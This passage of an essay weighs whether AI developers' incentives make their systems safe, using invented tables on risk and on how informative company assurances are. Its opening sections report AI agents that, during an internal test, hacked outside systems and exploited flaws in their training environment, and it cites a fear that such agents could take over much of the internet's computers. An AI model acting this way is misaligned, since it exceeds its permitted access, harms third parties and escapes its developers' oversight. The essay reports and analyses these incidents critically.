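Methods of containing the agents existed. OpenAI has since announced more isolated test environments and closer monitoring, which it expects to add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Incentives might explain why it did not use these measures earlier, because a company in a hurry might have settled for monitoring that needed less computing. We cannot tell from the public record whether this happened or OpenAI made an honest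 misjudgement.

Preventing the behaviour is harder. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting weaknesses in their training environment, which could make them do it more often. It said it had fixed the vast majority of the weaknesses it had observed, but could still miss some.

OpenAI was within reach of the law, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena in August, so the incident does not show what would happen with a developer beyond that reach. Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to one company.

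The error did show up in time to correct it, but mainly because the agents did little damage. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach 'warning shot' over autonomous AI agents*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that more capable agents with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents might take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei heads a rival company, but OpenAI did take a week to discover what its agents had done, and faster, more capable agents could do far more in that time.

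### Would developers be careful because they would die too?

An accident that killed everyone would kill the developer's executives too, but fear of death will restrain them only if they think they are in danger. The bank executives who lost fortunes in 2008 also had good reason to avoid a collapse but did not see it coming.

An executive who judged the danger correctly would still bear only a tiny part of it. Suppose a year's delay would lower the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points but reduce the value of her shares by $50m. If she values her own life at $1bn, the reduction in risk is worth $1m to her, so on selfish grounds she would not delay. If the world's 8 billion people value their lives at only $100,000 each, the same reduction is worth $800bn to them. She may also care about her family and friends, but they are a tiny fraction of the people at risk.

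Wanting to survive can also make an executive hurry, because delay could lead to deaths, perhaps including her own. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Someone with a 2% chance of dying next year from an illness that AI could cure might accept up to a two-percentage-point increase in the risk of extinction to get the cure in time. A healthy teenager would gain much less from the same bargain, and people not yet born would gain nothing from the haste.

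Many developers also believe that a rival would build the technology if they stopped. If an executive thinks her system has a 10% chance of causing extinction and her rival's has a 12% chance, she may think that finishing first saves lives. The rival's executives may think their system is the safer one. Both companies then hurry, although at most one can be right about whose system is safer.

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this reasoning. It argues that if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed because it thought its product could kill everyone, governments would take the danger seriously and other companies might respond. This could happen, but no company has tried it, and many of the closed company's staff might join less cautious rivals. The post is more convincing as a warning against treating "someone else will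 build it" as an established fact, because executives who want to continue have a reason to believe it without much evidence.

The shared-fate argument also applies only to disasters that would kill the executives themselves. An AI-assisted attack on another country's electricity grid could kill many people and leave the executives unharmed.

### Bad incentives need not mean unsafe AI

Conversely, even if developers bear too little of the harm, the AI they build will not necessarily be unsafe, because some people take more care than their incentives encourage. Winter and Bullock think companies' voluntary safety commitments partly reflect real concern. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings* (2026) mentions an employee who resigned with a warning that the industry was "gambling with our lives". Resigning is good evidence of sincerity, but if enough worried people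 leave, those who make the decisions may be less concerned than before.

The technical problem could also be easy. Mowshowitz accepts on thezvi that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects. Alexander's range implies a 70% to 95% chance that AI will not turn against humanity catastrophically, although he also worries about other bad outcomes. If methods like today's kept working on much more capable systems, even a fairly careless developer might build a safe one.

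The table uses invented figures to show how the value of care depends on the difficulty of the problem.

| Technical problem | Chance of disaster with a careless developer | Chance of disaster with a careful developer |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1% | 0.5% |
| Solvable with care | 40% | 2% |
| Beyond current methods | 90% | 85% |

Better incentives help most when the problem is hard but solvable, where care lowers the risk by 38 percentage points. They help much less when the problem is at either extreme of difficulty. People who agree completely about companies' incentives can still disagree about how dangerous AI is, because they disagree about how hard the problem is.

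### Can careful conduct make the risk very small?

Amodei believes AI is in the middle row. In his view, the chance of disaster varies with how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are capable enough for researchers to learn from their failures.

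Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this without explaining why Anthropic could build AI safely, or why the company would discover that it couldn't and then stop. He is right about the gap in the argument. Even if carelessness makes a risk larger, care may not be able to make it very small. For example, a surgeon's skill affects a patient's chances even in an operation that most patients do not survive.

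In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even if AI helps.

The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, also estimated how much time Anthropic's recent measures would gain. In its model, delaying the first stage of training by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. If Anthropic waited 14 days before using each new model for AI research, and kept doing so throughout a period of rapid progress, it would postpone the full automation of that research by about two weeks.

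These figures come from an uncertain model, but if they are roughly right, the six-week delay is better evidence that Anthropic was willing to make a sacrifice for safety than that the delay greatly reduced the danger.

On the available evidence, careful conduct would probably prevent many accidents like the one at Hugging Face, where people missed warnings and existing controls could have helped. Amodei's stronger claim, that such care can make the risk from much more capable systems very small, still needs support. His promise to stop would be easier to assess if Anthropic stated in advance which test results would make it stop.

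### How much is a developer's assurance worth?

People outside a company often have to rely on what it tells them about its models. Incentives affect how informative those statements are.

Suppose, for illustration, that 800 out of 1,000 models are safe, so an outsider starts with an 80% chance that a given model is safe. The developer says a model is safe in 95% of cases when it is and 60% of cases when it isn't. Otherwise it reports a serious problem, which is a mistake if the model is safe.

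| | Developer says the model is safe | Developer admits a serious problem |
|---|---|---|
| Model is safe | 760 | 40 |
| Model is unsafe | 120 | 80 |

The developer calls 880 models safe, and 760 of them are, so its assurance raises the chance that a model is safe only from 80% to about 86%. It admits a serious problem in 120 models, and 80 of them are unsafe, so an admission raises the chance that a model is unsafe from 20% to about 67%. The admission changes the estimate much more because the developer is eight times as likely to make it about an unsafe model as about a safe one.

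If penalties for false assurances cut the share of unsafe models that the developer called safe from 60% to 20%, an assurance would raise the chance that a model is safe to 95%. Warnings are weaker evidence when they are profitable. If frightening claims attracted customers and the developer reported serious problems in 30% of safe models, a warning would raise the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 25%.

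A company has reason to include warnings like those in Anthropic's prospectus whether the danger is large or small. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reported that the prospectus's risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, and included the chance that Anthropic's own technology could endanger humanity. A company that leaves out a risk may face a lawsuit, while an extra warning does it little harm, so it might include the same sentence whether the chance was one in ten or one in 10,000. Anthropic's disclosure that its models had bypassed restrictions is stronger evidence, because a company with no such incident would have had nothing similar to report.

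In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the filing contains little about risks to everyone else and proposes a second prospectus for the public. That prospectus would be most informative if it gave estimates that outsiders could later compare with what happened.

### A motive to speak does not make a claim false

Several critics regard developers' warnings as marketing. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford warning that its trucks might burst into flames, then saying it can do nothing while less cautious carmakers exist. This is a good criticism of Ford's conduct, since a company that believed its warning ought to repair the trucks or stop selling them. But it does not show that the warning is false.

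Someone who sells smoke alarms profits from warning homeowners about house fires, which are a real danger. Because he profits, he might give the same warning even if fires were very rare, so a homeowner should not conclude much from his sales pitch alone. She should look at the fire statistics. Treating his profit motive as proof that there is no danger would be as much of a mistake as believing everything he says.

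Companies can also have commercial and sincere motives at the same time. Kristy Loke, who researches Chinese AI governance, told Tom's Hardware that the timing of American companies' calls for slower development was suspicious, because cheap Chinese models were undercutting them. But she thought the companies also had real safety concerns.

*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In 1953, cigarette executives met in New York and chose to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies instead flood the public with warnings about possible future risks. Self-interest could explain both strategies, so it is a weak theory unless it specifies when a company will choose each one. Otherwise, people can interpret silence as hiding a danger and a warning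 as exaggerating one, and nothing a company says could count against the theory.

A more useful version would predict that companies talk freely about distant dangers that make their products sound powerful, and play down faults in their current products. It would count against this prediction if a developer voluntarily disclosed a damaging fault that no one else had found. OpenAI's disclosure in July is a poor test, because Hugging Face had already announced the breach.

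Investors' behaviour is not a good test of the warnings either. According to Hürriyet Daily News, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thinks buyers would demand a much lower price for the shares if the companies' warnings were accurate. Anthropic's shares rose on their first day. But share prices can be high even when the danger is serious, because shareholders do not pay for most harm to outsiders and nobody would profit from a correct bet on human extinction.

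Developers also know things that outsiders do not. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that they work with new models weeks before the public sees them and have early training data on future models months in advance. They are among the best-informed sources, so it makes more sense to check their claims than to ignore them all.

### What incentives can predict

Although incentives cannot tell us whether an AI system will be safe, they are useful for predicting three things:

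- **Where care will fall short.** Developers are likely to spend too little on preventing harm that is rare, difficult to trace or likely to fall on outsiders. Internal tests deserve particular attention because customers never see them, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one. Inspections that begin only when a company releases a model would miss such failures.
- **Whose claims need checking.** An assurance needs more scrutiny when the speaker would lose a launch or a share sale by saying the opposite. So does a warning that comes with a proposal to restrict the speaker's competitors. Researchers outside the companies can also have a book to sell or donors to satisfy, though they usually have less money at stake.
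- **Which promises will come under strain.** A promise is hardest to keep if its cost rises as the time to act approaches. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies called for a global slowdown, released flagship models and filed to sell shares within the same fortnight in June. Calling for a slowdown cost them little while nobody had agreed to one. Amodei's promise to stop would cost Anthropic most if the danger became clear just as its best model was ready to sell. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has said that slower releases would not undermine revenue growth. If she is right, OpenAI could keep a promise to slow down fairly cheaply, and doing so would be weaker evidence that it puts safety ahead of profit.
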